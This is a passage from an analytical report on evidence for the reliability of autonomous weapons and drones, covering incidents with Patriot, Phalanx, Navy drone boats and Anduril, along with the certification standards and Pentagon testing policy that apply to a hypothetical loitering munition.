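Patriot did much better against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine engagements in 2003 successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. Even nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The board notes that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of the 1991 Gulf War, did not break up in flight.

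It was difficult to count how many of those Scuds Patriot hit, even though they were large missiles fired over a few weeks while many people watched. According to UPI, the Pentagon claimed immediately after the 1991 war that Patriot had shot down 41 of the 42 it targeted. It later reduced its estimates to 70% of those fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, put the figure nearer 9%, and an outside physicist put it near zero.

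Several other defences with automatic modes have been in service for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American policy group, lists Phalanx and the US Navy's Aegis combat system alongside Patriot. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can automatically detect, track and fire on a missile approaching a ship. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

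Phalanx selects targets by speed and direction, and its crew can keep it switched off or under manual control until they expect an attack. But these criteria don't distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. In a 1996 exercise, people sent an American A-6 towing a practice target into the area where a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx was about to fire. The gun shot down the A-6, and both crew members ejected safely.

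Long service can be weak evidence that a weapon works, because a gun that has spent 30 years on a ship may never have fired at a real missile. Its record would then consist mostly of test shots and years in which nothing happened. Long experience also doesn't prevent every error. The U.S. Navy investigated the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg for friendly fire on a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, more than 20 years after White's death.

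### Drone boats off California

In 2025 the US Navy tested small unmanned boats around Channel Islands Harbor in California. Their software controlled course, speed and distance from other vessels. The boats did not choose targets and carried no live ammunition.

On 23 June, a support vessel was towing one of these boats out of the harbour when the boat accelerated and capsized the vessel, throwing its captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blames an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine. According to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, published in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, L3Harris's software had to keep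 the boat 80 metres from all other objects, so the boat began moving away from the vessel towing it.

The 80-metre rule is sensible at sea, but the boat could not obey it on a tow rope that was presumably much shorter than 80 metres. The Navy had planned to switch on the software only when the boats were well out to sea, so being under tow was outside the operating envelope, but one mistaken message removed the lock. Unlike the pilots who rode in the X-62A, the captain could not take control of the boat. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proved able to control a mix of craft from different manufacturers.

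Jeans, reporting for Reuters, describes a second accident during a test in July, when one boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side and jumped over its deck. One boat was built by Saronic and the other by its rival BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

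The Navy office that bought the boats had announced a successful demonstration of their control software in April. The demonstration was probably good evidence that one boat could follow instructions, but it didn't show what the others would do when one stopped. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a lone boat, but it is dangerous when other fast boats are close behind.

### Anduril's test failures and its reply

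Anduril, an American weapons company, had a similar problem that May. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* relays a Wall Street Journal report that more than a dozen drone boats running its Lattice software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. The Journal also reported that in August, one of the company's interceptor drones crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and a mechanical fault damaged the engine of its unmanned fighter before a planned test flight.

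Anduril's Altius, a winged drone that can carry out surveillance or attack with a warhead, is closer to the munition. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes two Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025. In one, an aircraft released an Altius to see whether it could start flying and conduct surveillance, and the drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. In the other, an Altius spiralled to earth. Both drones failed before they had any chance to recognise a target, so the crashes are evidence about launching and flying, not about perception.

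Anduril called the failures "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours in total. Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed. Two failures in 200 comparable flights would rule out a failure rate above about 3%, but two in 20 would only rule out a rate above 28%. Anduril's larger totals do not help much in estimating the rate, because they mix different products, versions and purposes.

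Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company's reply at length. Anduril writes that "we do fail … a lot", that it runs thousands of tests a year, and that failures are essential to development. It describes one case in which a software fault made a launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed the problem, and an Altius flew successfully two days later. Anduril also describes towing several boats ashore, apparently after the May failure, and correcting the software before testing resumed.

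This seems a fair defence of developmental testing, since a company that never crashed anything would probably be testing too gently. But a successful flight after a repair is only one trial of the repaired version. Anduril was also selling the Altius as battle-ready, and that claim needs evidence from a version that engineers have stopped changing. The Pentagon announced another purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the Air Force demonstration.

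Favourable results can be just as hard to interpret. Anduril claims that an American brigade with its Ghost X helicopter drone performed "300 percent more effectively" against a practice enemy than units without it. The claim, as Chomsky reports it, does not define effectiveness or describe how the units otherwise differed. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, reports a 100% hit rate for the Altius in live-fire tests against targets at sea, but does not give the number of shots. Five hits out of five would be compatible with a true hit rate of 55%, and ten out of ten with 74%.

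Official trials in 2026 were larger. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its second competition in September. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Neros and Perennial Autonomy scored highest, and describes the aim as finding companies that can make good, cheap drones. A competition like this helps a buyer choose between drones tested under the same conditions, but even the best drone may not be good enough, and the ranking might change against a different jammer.

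Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a US Navy exercise that year in which a swarm of drones attacked a retired frigate. The exercise showed that ships lacked dedicated staff to coordinate the drones, a gap that is easy to overlook when engineers run the test. An empty frigate doesn't jam, move or shoot back, so the exercise was a better test of organisation than of performance against an enemy.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

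In Ukraine, both sides constantly jam drones. Anduril says that intense electronic warfare early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10% to 15%. Reuters reports that about 40 of Anduril's first Ghost drones went to Ukraine, and that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could throw them off course. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming and that it fixed them in the Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023.

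Automatic terminal guidance is a popular remedy for jamming. A pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen, and the software then follows the target's image and steers the last few hundred metres, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has chosen the target, a drone that does only this is not an autonomous weapon. Supporters claim that terminal guidance greatly increases hit rates, which is plausible because drones often lose their link near the ground, just before impact.

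The size of the gain depends on what people count. In this invented example, stronger jamming stops more drones before they get near a target:

| | Ordinary drones | With terminal guidance | Ordinary, stronger jamming | With terminal guidance, stronger jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Get near a target | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep their link or lock on | 15 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
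| Hit | 12 | 36 | 4 | 12 |

Terminal guidance raises the hit rate per launch from 12% to 36%. A manufacturer could instead divide the 36 hits by the 45 drones that locked on, and advertise an increase from 12% to 80%. If stronger jamming cut the hit rate per launch by two-thirds, to 12%, that 80% would stay the same. An army that compared its new drones only with last year's ordinary ones, which also hit 12% of the time, would conclude that terminal guidance had stopped helping. But terminal guidance would still triple the number of hits compared with ordinary drones flown under the same jamming.

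If the best pilots get the new equipment first and use it on easier targets, their hit rate will rise even if the software does nothing. Someone also has to confirm each hit, and the Scud estimates showed that counts by the weapon's owners can be far too high.

A fair trial would assign the two kinds of drone at random to the same crews on the same days, count every launch, and repeat the comparison each month to see how long the gain lasted. With 200 drones of each kind, the 24-point difference in the example would have a margin of error of about eight points. This would be a small trial for Ukraine, whose government says it sent a million drones to the front in 2024. Ukraine may well have such figures. It shares combat recordings with allies, but its armed forces told Reuters that state secrecy laws restrict information about how effective weapons are. Outsiders therefore have little way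 to check a manufacturer's percentage, including Anduril's 10% to 15%, for which Chomsky gives no number of launches or definition of a hit.

Users of the same drone can also disagree about it. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* reports that front-line soldiers of Ukraine's SBU security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 after finding that it crashed and missed its targets. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters in 2025 that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a recent delivery. Both may be right, since the versions and missions may have differed, and a drone that works over the Black Sea could fail over trenches where jamming is heavy.

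### Failures without an enemy

Most of these failures did not require an enemy who understood the system. The American boats collided in home waters. Central Command reported that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the Iraq war, and both Patriot shootings resulted from the coalition's own mistakes. Among the cases here, only the drones in Ukraine faced an opponent deliberately trying to defeat them, and the early models did badly. The public record therefore probably overstates how well these systems would perform against an adaptive adversary.

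Many of the faults also arose between parts that might each have passed a separate test. Patriot's design relied on crews to catch the software's mistakes, but the crews trusted the software to be right. The towed boat's software was following its distance rule while the operator thought it was switched off. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Patriot shootings alongside the loss of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, so operators' difficulties with such systems are not limited to one weapon or country.

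None of the cases shows how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, which is what the munition's testers most need to know. If a munition makes that mistake behind enemy lines, its owners may never find out, and if they do, they have reasons to keep it secret. The Patriot cases became public because allied crews died and their governments held inquiries, although the full Defense Science Board report is classified. Reuters obtained videos of the boat collision, and a clip of a Ghost X spinning out of control appeared on Instagram. The public tends to hear about successful trials from the companies that sell the weapons.

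Counting published failures can't show which company's weapons are more reliable, because a company that tests more often, or in a public harbour, will probably attract more reports. The details of a failure can still help other test teams. According to Manson, rival boat makers began to share safety lessons after the June capsizing.

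## What do safety and airworthiness standards certify, and where do they stop?

For decades, aviation has shared lessons from accidents, partly by writing them into certification standards, which set out the evidence an authority must see before it approves a system. These standards suit much of the munition, because its wings, battery and autopilot resemble those of earlier aircraft, but they are poorly suited to its target recogniser.

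Conventional certification starts from a fixed design, so that the evidence applies to the delivered product. Engineers write down what the design must do and trace each requirement to the part or line of code that implements it. They also list the hazards, rank them by severity and probability, and do more work on the worse ones. A fault in an airliner's flight controls could kill everyone on board, so its software needs far more evidence than the software that dims the cabin lights.

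### Airborne software

American and European regulators accept DO-178C as the normal way to show that the software in a civil aircraft is fit for use. The standard sorts software into five levels. Level A covers software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and level E covers software whose failure has no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software 26. Developers have to show that they specified, wrote and tested the software with enough care for its level, but they don't have to measure its failure rate.

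Two of the checks matter most here. The first is traceability in both directions. Every requirement must lead to some code, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement, so that the program does only what the requirements call for. The second is structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. Suppose the munition may attack only if it is inside its assigned area, its confidence is above 90%, and no protected site is nearby. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different condition fails alone.

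*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explains why neither check works for neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from numerical weights that people can't interpret, so engineers can't link individual weights to specific requirements. Every input also exercises all of the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The munition's team could test the recogniser on one picture of a tank and truthfully report full coverage.

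### The recogniser under MIL-STD-882E

DO-178C is a civil document about software. American weapons programmes also use a broader military standard, MIL-STD-882E, which covers hazards from every part of a system, from design to disposal (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012). It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, so a mistaken attack on a bus counts even if every component worked. A 2023 amendment, Change 1, made this more explicit by adding a definition of civilian harm and directing programmes to include measures against it in their requirements (DeLuca and Vega, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, 2024).

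The munition's recogniser would go through the standard roughly like this:

1. The team names the hazard: the recogniser labels a bus as an armoured vehicle, and the munition attacks it.
2. The team ranks the severity. The attack could kill people, so it is "Catastrophic", the worst of four categories.
3. The team estimates the probability. The ministry's limit of one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements would make it "Remote" for a single munition, meaning unlikely but possible. Combined with the severity, that gives a "Serious" risk.
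4. The team rates how much control the software has. Nobody can intervene after launch, and the runtime monitor can't tell a bus from a tank, so the recogniser belongs in the top category, "Autonomous".
5. The team looks up the work this combination requires. It has to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
6. The team does the work and uses the results to reassess the risk.

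The third step can give two different results, because the standard describes each probability level once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. An army that used 100,000 munitions would expect about ten wrongful attacks, which fits the fleet description of the next level up, "Will occur several times". The risk would then be "High" instead of "Serious", although the munition is the same. The estimate also assumes that the probability stays constant, but an enemy who wants the munition to hit buses can raise it.

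The standard doesn't rely on failure probability for software, which it describes as "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function and impossible to derive from historical data. Instead, it bases the amount of work on the severity and the software's degree of control, which is why the sixth step matters so much.

At that step the team can no longer produce the evidence. It can analyse the requirements, check that the architecture never sends an attack command without the recogniser's approval, and show that the code performs the recogniser's calculations correctly. But the standard defines software as both instructions and data, so an analysis of the code should presumably include the recogniser's millions of weights. No engineer can read those weights and work out whether the recogniser will mistake a certain bus for a tank. Testing would have to make up for the missing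 analysis, which means 29,956 engagements without a wrongful attack, in conditions that represent a war that hasn't happened yet.

When work of this kind is incomplete, MIL-STD-882E requires the team to record the software's contribution to the risk as "High" and pass it to the programme manager, who must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a high risk. This is an honest way to treat a gap because it puts the decision on record, but paying for more work helps only if money can fill the gap. The rule also does not prevent the munition from entering service.

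A team might also declare the work complete after inspecting the code and running some tests, without examining the weights. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) refers engineers to two guides for analysing software, a Pentagon handbook from 2010 and NATO's AOP-52 from 2008. Both predate the common use of deep learning in image recognition, and the team could argue that it had done what they describe. The documented risk would then fall even though no one knew any more about the bus.

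The standard is more useful for deciding what to do about the hazard. It lists remedies from most to least effective: remove the hazard by design, reduce it by changing the design, add protective devices, add warnings, and finally rely on procedures and training. For the munition, removing the hazard might mean having a person choose each target, which would make it a different kind of weapon. Reducing it might mean using a smaller warhead or a smaller box. Warnings would not protect the passengers on the bus. The standard also advises against relying on procedures alone when a hazard could kill.

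Some wrongful attacks happen without any fault that a conventional hazard analysis would look for. Patriot's software followed its rules when it classified the Tornado, but those rules were too broad. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how the US Army's aviation safety office uses system-theoretic process analysis to find such cases. The analysis starts with a command and looks for ways it could be unsafe. The munition might attack when it shouldn't, fail to attack when troops depend on it, or attack ten seconds late, after a bus has pulled up beside the tank. A continuous action, such as circling, might also stop too soon or go on too long.

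When the office applied the method to future Army aircraft and the drones they launch, it found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. But the method can't measure how often the recogniser will be wrong, and Mutuel describes it as an avenue, not a complete solution. She also writes in her slides that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. The office expected to review AI systems up to the level at which a person can still override their decisions, and a munition that nobody can recall would be one level above that.

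### Safe to fly

An airworthiness authority has a narrower job. According to AcqNotes' *Airworthiness Certification*, a guide to American military procurement, the certificate shows that an aircraft can safely begin, sustain and end a flight within approved limits such as speed, weight and height. This test doesn't quite fit a munition, which is meant to explode at the end of its flight.

The main American document is MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). It covers aircraft with and without crews, and its criteria range from structures and propulsion to software and the fitting of weapons. The handbook is only guidance and cannot be cited as a requirement. Each armed service's airworthiness authority uses it to draw up a list of criteria for a particular aircraft, which the developer must then meet. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification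 Criteria* (2018) follows the same model, since all of its criteria were revised to match the American handbook.

NATO also has STANAG 4671, which sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing military drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kg. A munition small enough for two soldiers to carry would weigh well under 150 kg, so its makers would have to look elsewhere for requirements.

Safety and airworthiness standards would have been relevant to the Altius drones that crashed in Florida, but they have little bearing on what a drone does when it is flying well. A munition could launch cleanly, hold its altitude, stay inside its assigned area, and dive accurately into a bus it should not have attacked. The flight would still comply with its airworthiness certificate, and an investigator who examined only the flight would find no fault.

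Choosing the right target usually counts as performance rather than safety or airworthiness, and other people certify it. *AER(EP).P-516* (2025), from the Italian Directorate for the Aeronautical Armaments and Airworthiness, distinguishes airworthiness requirements from performance requirements, and military aircraft must meet both. Mutuel explains that the US Army uses one certificate to confirm that equipment is safe for soldiers when used as intended, and a separate one to confirm that it meets its performance requirements.

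Separating safety from performance is sensible for a radio or a truck, but a munition that attacks a bus by mistake has both a safety problem and a performance problem. A safety office might leave target recognition to the performance testers, who then report that the munition hits 90% of its targets. Neither group would necessarily measure how often it attacks something else. The 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E should make this omission less likely because it brings civilian harm into the safety review, but reviewers still need someone to supply the error rate.

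### Standards written for learning systems

Engineers have known for years that the older standards don't fit machine learning, and several groups have tried to write better ones. UL 4600, published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires the maker to present an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptable for its stated use. It lists many topics the argument must address, but sets no pass mark. It also relies on companies to track how their vehicles perform in service and correct the argument when it proves wrong. The munition's makers would have far less data from service than Waymo has.

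In 2021 the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building such an argument about a single machine-learning component. It covers safety requirements, data collection, training, testing and installation in the finished system. The data must be relevant to the intended conditions, complete, balanced and accurate, and developers must test the finished model on data not used to train it. The munition's team could follow most of this method, but its data would not be complete, because it can't collect pictures of decoys that the enemy is still hiding.

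Aviation's own attempt at a standard for AI is called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics. The two organisations formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why engineers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI. The committee then looked to other standards and guidelines for help. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compares these with the committee's list of objectives and finds only three that cover more than half of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues name UL 4600 and AMLAS among the sources for the new standard.

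Progress on the standard has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft in early December 2026, with a target date of 31 December.

The draft divides the work into two parts. In the first, developers define what the model must do, gather and check the data, and train and test the model. In the second, they turn the trained model into ordinary aircraft software under DO-178C and show that it still behaves as it did in training. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies the second part to a model that estimates a helicopter's weight, turning the model's requirements into DO-178C requirements. The munition's makers could probably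 use the same procedure to move their recogniser from a data centre to a small onboard computer without changing its answers. The first part covers whether those answers are correct.

The first edition wouldn't cover the munition anyway. It applies only to models that developers train in advance on labelled examples, and only up to level C, two levels below the one for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Developers can't use the standard at all if a hazard assessment gives a higher level, as it surely would for an error that kills a busload of people. Europe's aviation regulator has set a similar limit for its first approvals, and doesn't allow developers to claim a lower level just because the model is a small part of a larger system.

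In civil regulators' early cases, the right answers are also easier to establish, an advantage that has little to do with how dangerous the systems are. Collins built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on a way to approve it at level D. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answers. A ground crew can establish a helicopter's true weight just as easily by putting it on scales. The munition's team has no such reference for identifying a shape under a net.

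European guidance also requires developers to put a limit on how much worse a model might do on new data than on test data. For a model tested on n independent pictures that it has never seen, a standard formula gives such a limit with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 pictures, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a recogniser that got 5% of the test pictures wrong should get no more than 6.2% wrong in use. Like the rule of three, this holds only if conditions in use match those in the test. A helicopter operator can make a good case that they will, but an enemy can change the conditions a munition faces the day after its test, for example by hanging up nets.

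Regulators disagree about how much to rely on a good development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. It wants evidence of properties such as the model's expected error and how much a small change in input alters the output. It also expects developers' data to cover the whole range of valid inputs. That seems possible for an altitude adviser that uses a limited set of measurements, but it isn't possible for an image recogniser whose inputs each contain 150,000 values.

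| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it assumes about data | Treatment of an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Published in 2020 and revised since | Evidence before release, then a steady supply from vehicles in service | Requires a security plan but leaves the details to other standards |
| AMLAS | Published in 2021 as guidance | Developers can collect data that cover the intended conditions | No separate stage for modelling an enemy |
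| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Developers have labelled, complete and representative data | Information security is out of scope, with a separate report in draft |

The separate report on information security will probably cover threats such as corrupted training data and altered software, which the munition's makers also need to address. It is less likely to help with a decoy such as a wooden tank, which is meant to fool the recogniser without anyone tampering with a computer.

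### Adapt civil standards or write military ones?

Armed forces could adapt these civil documents or write their own. In an August 2026 white paper, Sofia and colleagues argue for adapting civil technology and methods. They write that engineers have already proved many of these methods in cars, factories and power networks, often under dependability requirements as strict as those in defence. Their main concern is speed, because armed forces keep vehicles and aircraft for decades while the software inside may have to change within days. Their example is a system certified in 2025 that must one day run models trained on data from 2040 without being recertified from scratch.

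Their remedy is incremental certification, in which a change to one module reopens only the arguments that depend on it. This would help a great deal with the autopilot, since a new type of camouflage doesn't affect how the munition turns. It would help much less with the recogniser, which needs updating most often, because each retraining can reopen all of its evidence.

Sofia and colleagues acknowledge that existing certification can't deal with learned behaviour or with an adversary trying to break the system. They add that civil safety engineering often relies on stopping when something goes wrong, whereas a military system that stops may fail its mission. These limits could support the opposite conclusion, that armed forces need standards designed for combat from the start. Civil standards also mainly protect passengers and bystanders from accidents, and don't specify how many wrongful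 attacks are acceptable.

In 2021 the Pentagon set up a working group to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, replace it with a standard from outside government, or combine the two. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that by October 2024 the group had found 62 gaps in the standard but had not yet decided. One option was a civil standard with a military annex. Mutuel's slides from the same year list AI and civilian harm as subjects for the next revision. A standards catalogue still lists the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version.

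The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September, promotes software reuse to deliver new capabilities sooner. Reuse can save safety work if the conditions stay the same. But a recogniser developed for reconnaissance needs new evidence before it controls a warhead, even if its weights are unchanged.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from failing to distinguish gaps in civil standards that military authors could fill from gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. Civil standards have no threat model for decoys because civil engineers never needed one. Military authors could add one, along with rules for classified test data and a limit on wrongful attacks. But civil standards also have no way to predict how a neural network will respond to an image unlike any in its tests, because nobody has found one. A military committee would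 face the same problem with fewer engineers and less data.

An annex therefore looks more promising than a complete military replacement. The munition's makers could keep using DO-178C for the autopilot and the civil rules for managing data and software versions, while the annex focused on the decision to attack. The annex would still have to specify what happens at the sixth step of MIL-STD-882E, when the team has no analysis of the weights to submit. It could forbid the weapon, restrict it to places without civilians, or let an official accept the risk, all of which are decisions about policy and law more than about engineering.

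## What do weapons policy and law require to be tested?

In the United States, policy leaves much of that decision to a few senior officials. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) updates a 2012 policy. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. For the munition, that judgment might mean choosing where and when to launch it. The directive also requires testing against an enemy who adapts, which civil standards mostly leave out.

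### What a test has to show

Under the directive, testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator, and because the munition can't ask anyone, it has to stop.

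The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these results, as Paul Scharre points out in an annotated copy published by CNAS (2023), an American think tank. The newer, softer wording seems more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure anything. But the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. It sets no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and instead makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for work on them. A team with 299 clean flights and a team with 2,995 could therefore both claim to have met the requirement.

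Somebody also has to interpret "realistic and practicable" by deciding what this enemy could plausibly do. If analysts conclude that it can't afford decoys with heaters and metal skins, the test team may leave those decoys out. Limiting tests to plausible threats is sensible, but it depends on intelligence that the enemy is trying to corrupt.

The glossary is usefully stricter than the main text in that it lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of a weapon's failure. If a heated decoy fools the munition, testers therefore have to count that as a failure of the weapon. A weapon also can't pass a test by never attacking, because developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Somebody in authority again has to decide what is acceptable.

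### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before it enters service. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and the test plans. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then check that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy actions, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, that somebody will monitor it in service, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

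Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

| Weapon | How the directive would probably treat it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| GBU-12 laser-guided bomb | Outside the directive, because an operator guides it | No |
| Drone that follows a target its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx gun defending its own ship under supervision | Exempt as a defence against urgent or mass attacks on a crewed platform | No |
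| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Exempt as non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| The munition | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

Under the directive, a weapon that searches for a particular model of tank is autonomous, because the model is only a general class of targets. The munition's makers might argue that the operator has already selected its targets by telling it to search for one type of armoured vehicle, but the operator would have to select something more specific, such as a particular formation of tanks.

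Whether a defensive weapon is exempt from the extra check by senior officials depends on its role, regardless of its record. Patriot would probably qualify when it defends a base against missiles under an operator's supervision, even though its classification errors contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen. Exempt weapons must still be tested, because the directive's section on testing covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

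The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the testing section, so the policy still requires the team to test the weapon. But after a waiver, no senior official has to confirm that the tests were adequate.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). A single published case would greatly clarify what "sufficient confidence" means in practice.

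### Testing again after a change

Suppose the enemy starts using a new camouflage net after the munition enters service, and engineers retrain the recogniser on pictures of it. The directive requires them to test the change and make sure it hasn't degraded any "critical safety features". It also requires tailored tests for each new operating state, such as a mode in which the munition waits for a bus to leave. If engineers change how the weapon moves from one state to another, they may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system.

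Retraining the recogniser might not do either of these things. The munition still searches, identifies and attacks in the same order, though it may now identify different vehicles. The strictest retesting rule might therefore not apply to the change most likely to affect whom the munition kills. A careful test office would treat target recognition as a critical safety feature, but the directive doesn't clearly require it to.

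A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This rule doesn't cover an unmodified munition that meets a new decoy, but the armed service that owns the munition must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. The service would find this difficult because the munition destroys itself and may not send back a record of what it hit.

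The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. This makes sense against an enemy who adapts, but each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. The directive encourages automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, presumably because nobody could repeat hundreds of flights after every update.

### Test data that developers can't see

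More detailed instructions come from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, divides the data for an AI system into four sets:

| Dataset | Contents | Who has it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers and testers | Teach the model |
| Validation | Drawn from the same population as the training data | Developers and testers | Adjust the model's settings during training |
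| Test | Possibly drawn from the same population again | Developers and testers | Measure the finished model's abilities and limits |
| Independent test | No case in common with the other three, and some unfamiliar conditions | Testers only | Evaluate performance in operational use |

(The manual uses "validation" here in the machine-learning engineers' narrow sense.)

The fourth set matters most because developers who can see a test tend to improve their score on it, sometimes without improving the system. The manual therefore requires testers to withhold this set from developers. It also requires contracts to give the government access to developers' data and models, which some vendors refuse to share.

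Keeping the pictures secret isn't quite enough, because developers can learn from the scores. For example, developers might submit 20 versions of the recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to be tested on the same 1,000 hidden pictures. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 91.8% by luck. The developers would naturally choose that version and report its score. According to the manual, the hidden set should grow over time, which helps if testers score the final version on new pictures.

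The rule that the sets have no case in common still allows near-duplicates. Two frames of the same tank, filmed a tenth of a second apart, count as different cases but test almost the same thing. The munition's team would do better to assign each flight, place and date to only one set. However, the manual also asks for conditions unlike those in the training data, so a set made only of neighbouring frames would probably not satisfy it.

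Testers can base those conditions on existing scenarios, such as the ones the Pentagon uses to plan future wars, which gives them a starting point when no recordings exist. But these scenarios are predictions, and the enemy has no reason to follow them. The developers may also have trained the munition for the same scenarios.

The independent set "may contain real data, synthetic data, or both", so a team could apparently fill it with computer-generated pictures. It may have to, for example to include a decoy that nobody has photographed. The test plan must state which data are synthetic, and a separate manual covers the validation of simulators. Testers should also report the scores on real and synthetic data separately. If a recogniser is right on 96% of 9,000 synthetic pictures and 80% of 1,000 real ones, its combined score is 94.4%, which hides the much lower score on real pictures.

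The manual also requires testing against attacks on the AI itself, including corrupted training data and attempts to deceive the finished model. It sets no pass mark or minimum dataset size.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, which it treats as the area with the most mature test procedures. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", which DOT&E planned to add once suitable test procedures had matured. The manual would therefore cover the munition's recogniser, but not a search pattern the munition learned by reinforcement, or air-combat agents that learned in the same way. It does still tell testers to plan for hallucinations, a fault usually associated with generative AI.

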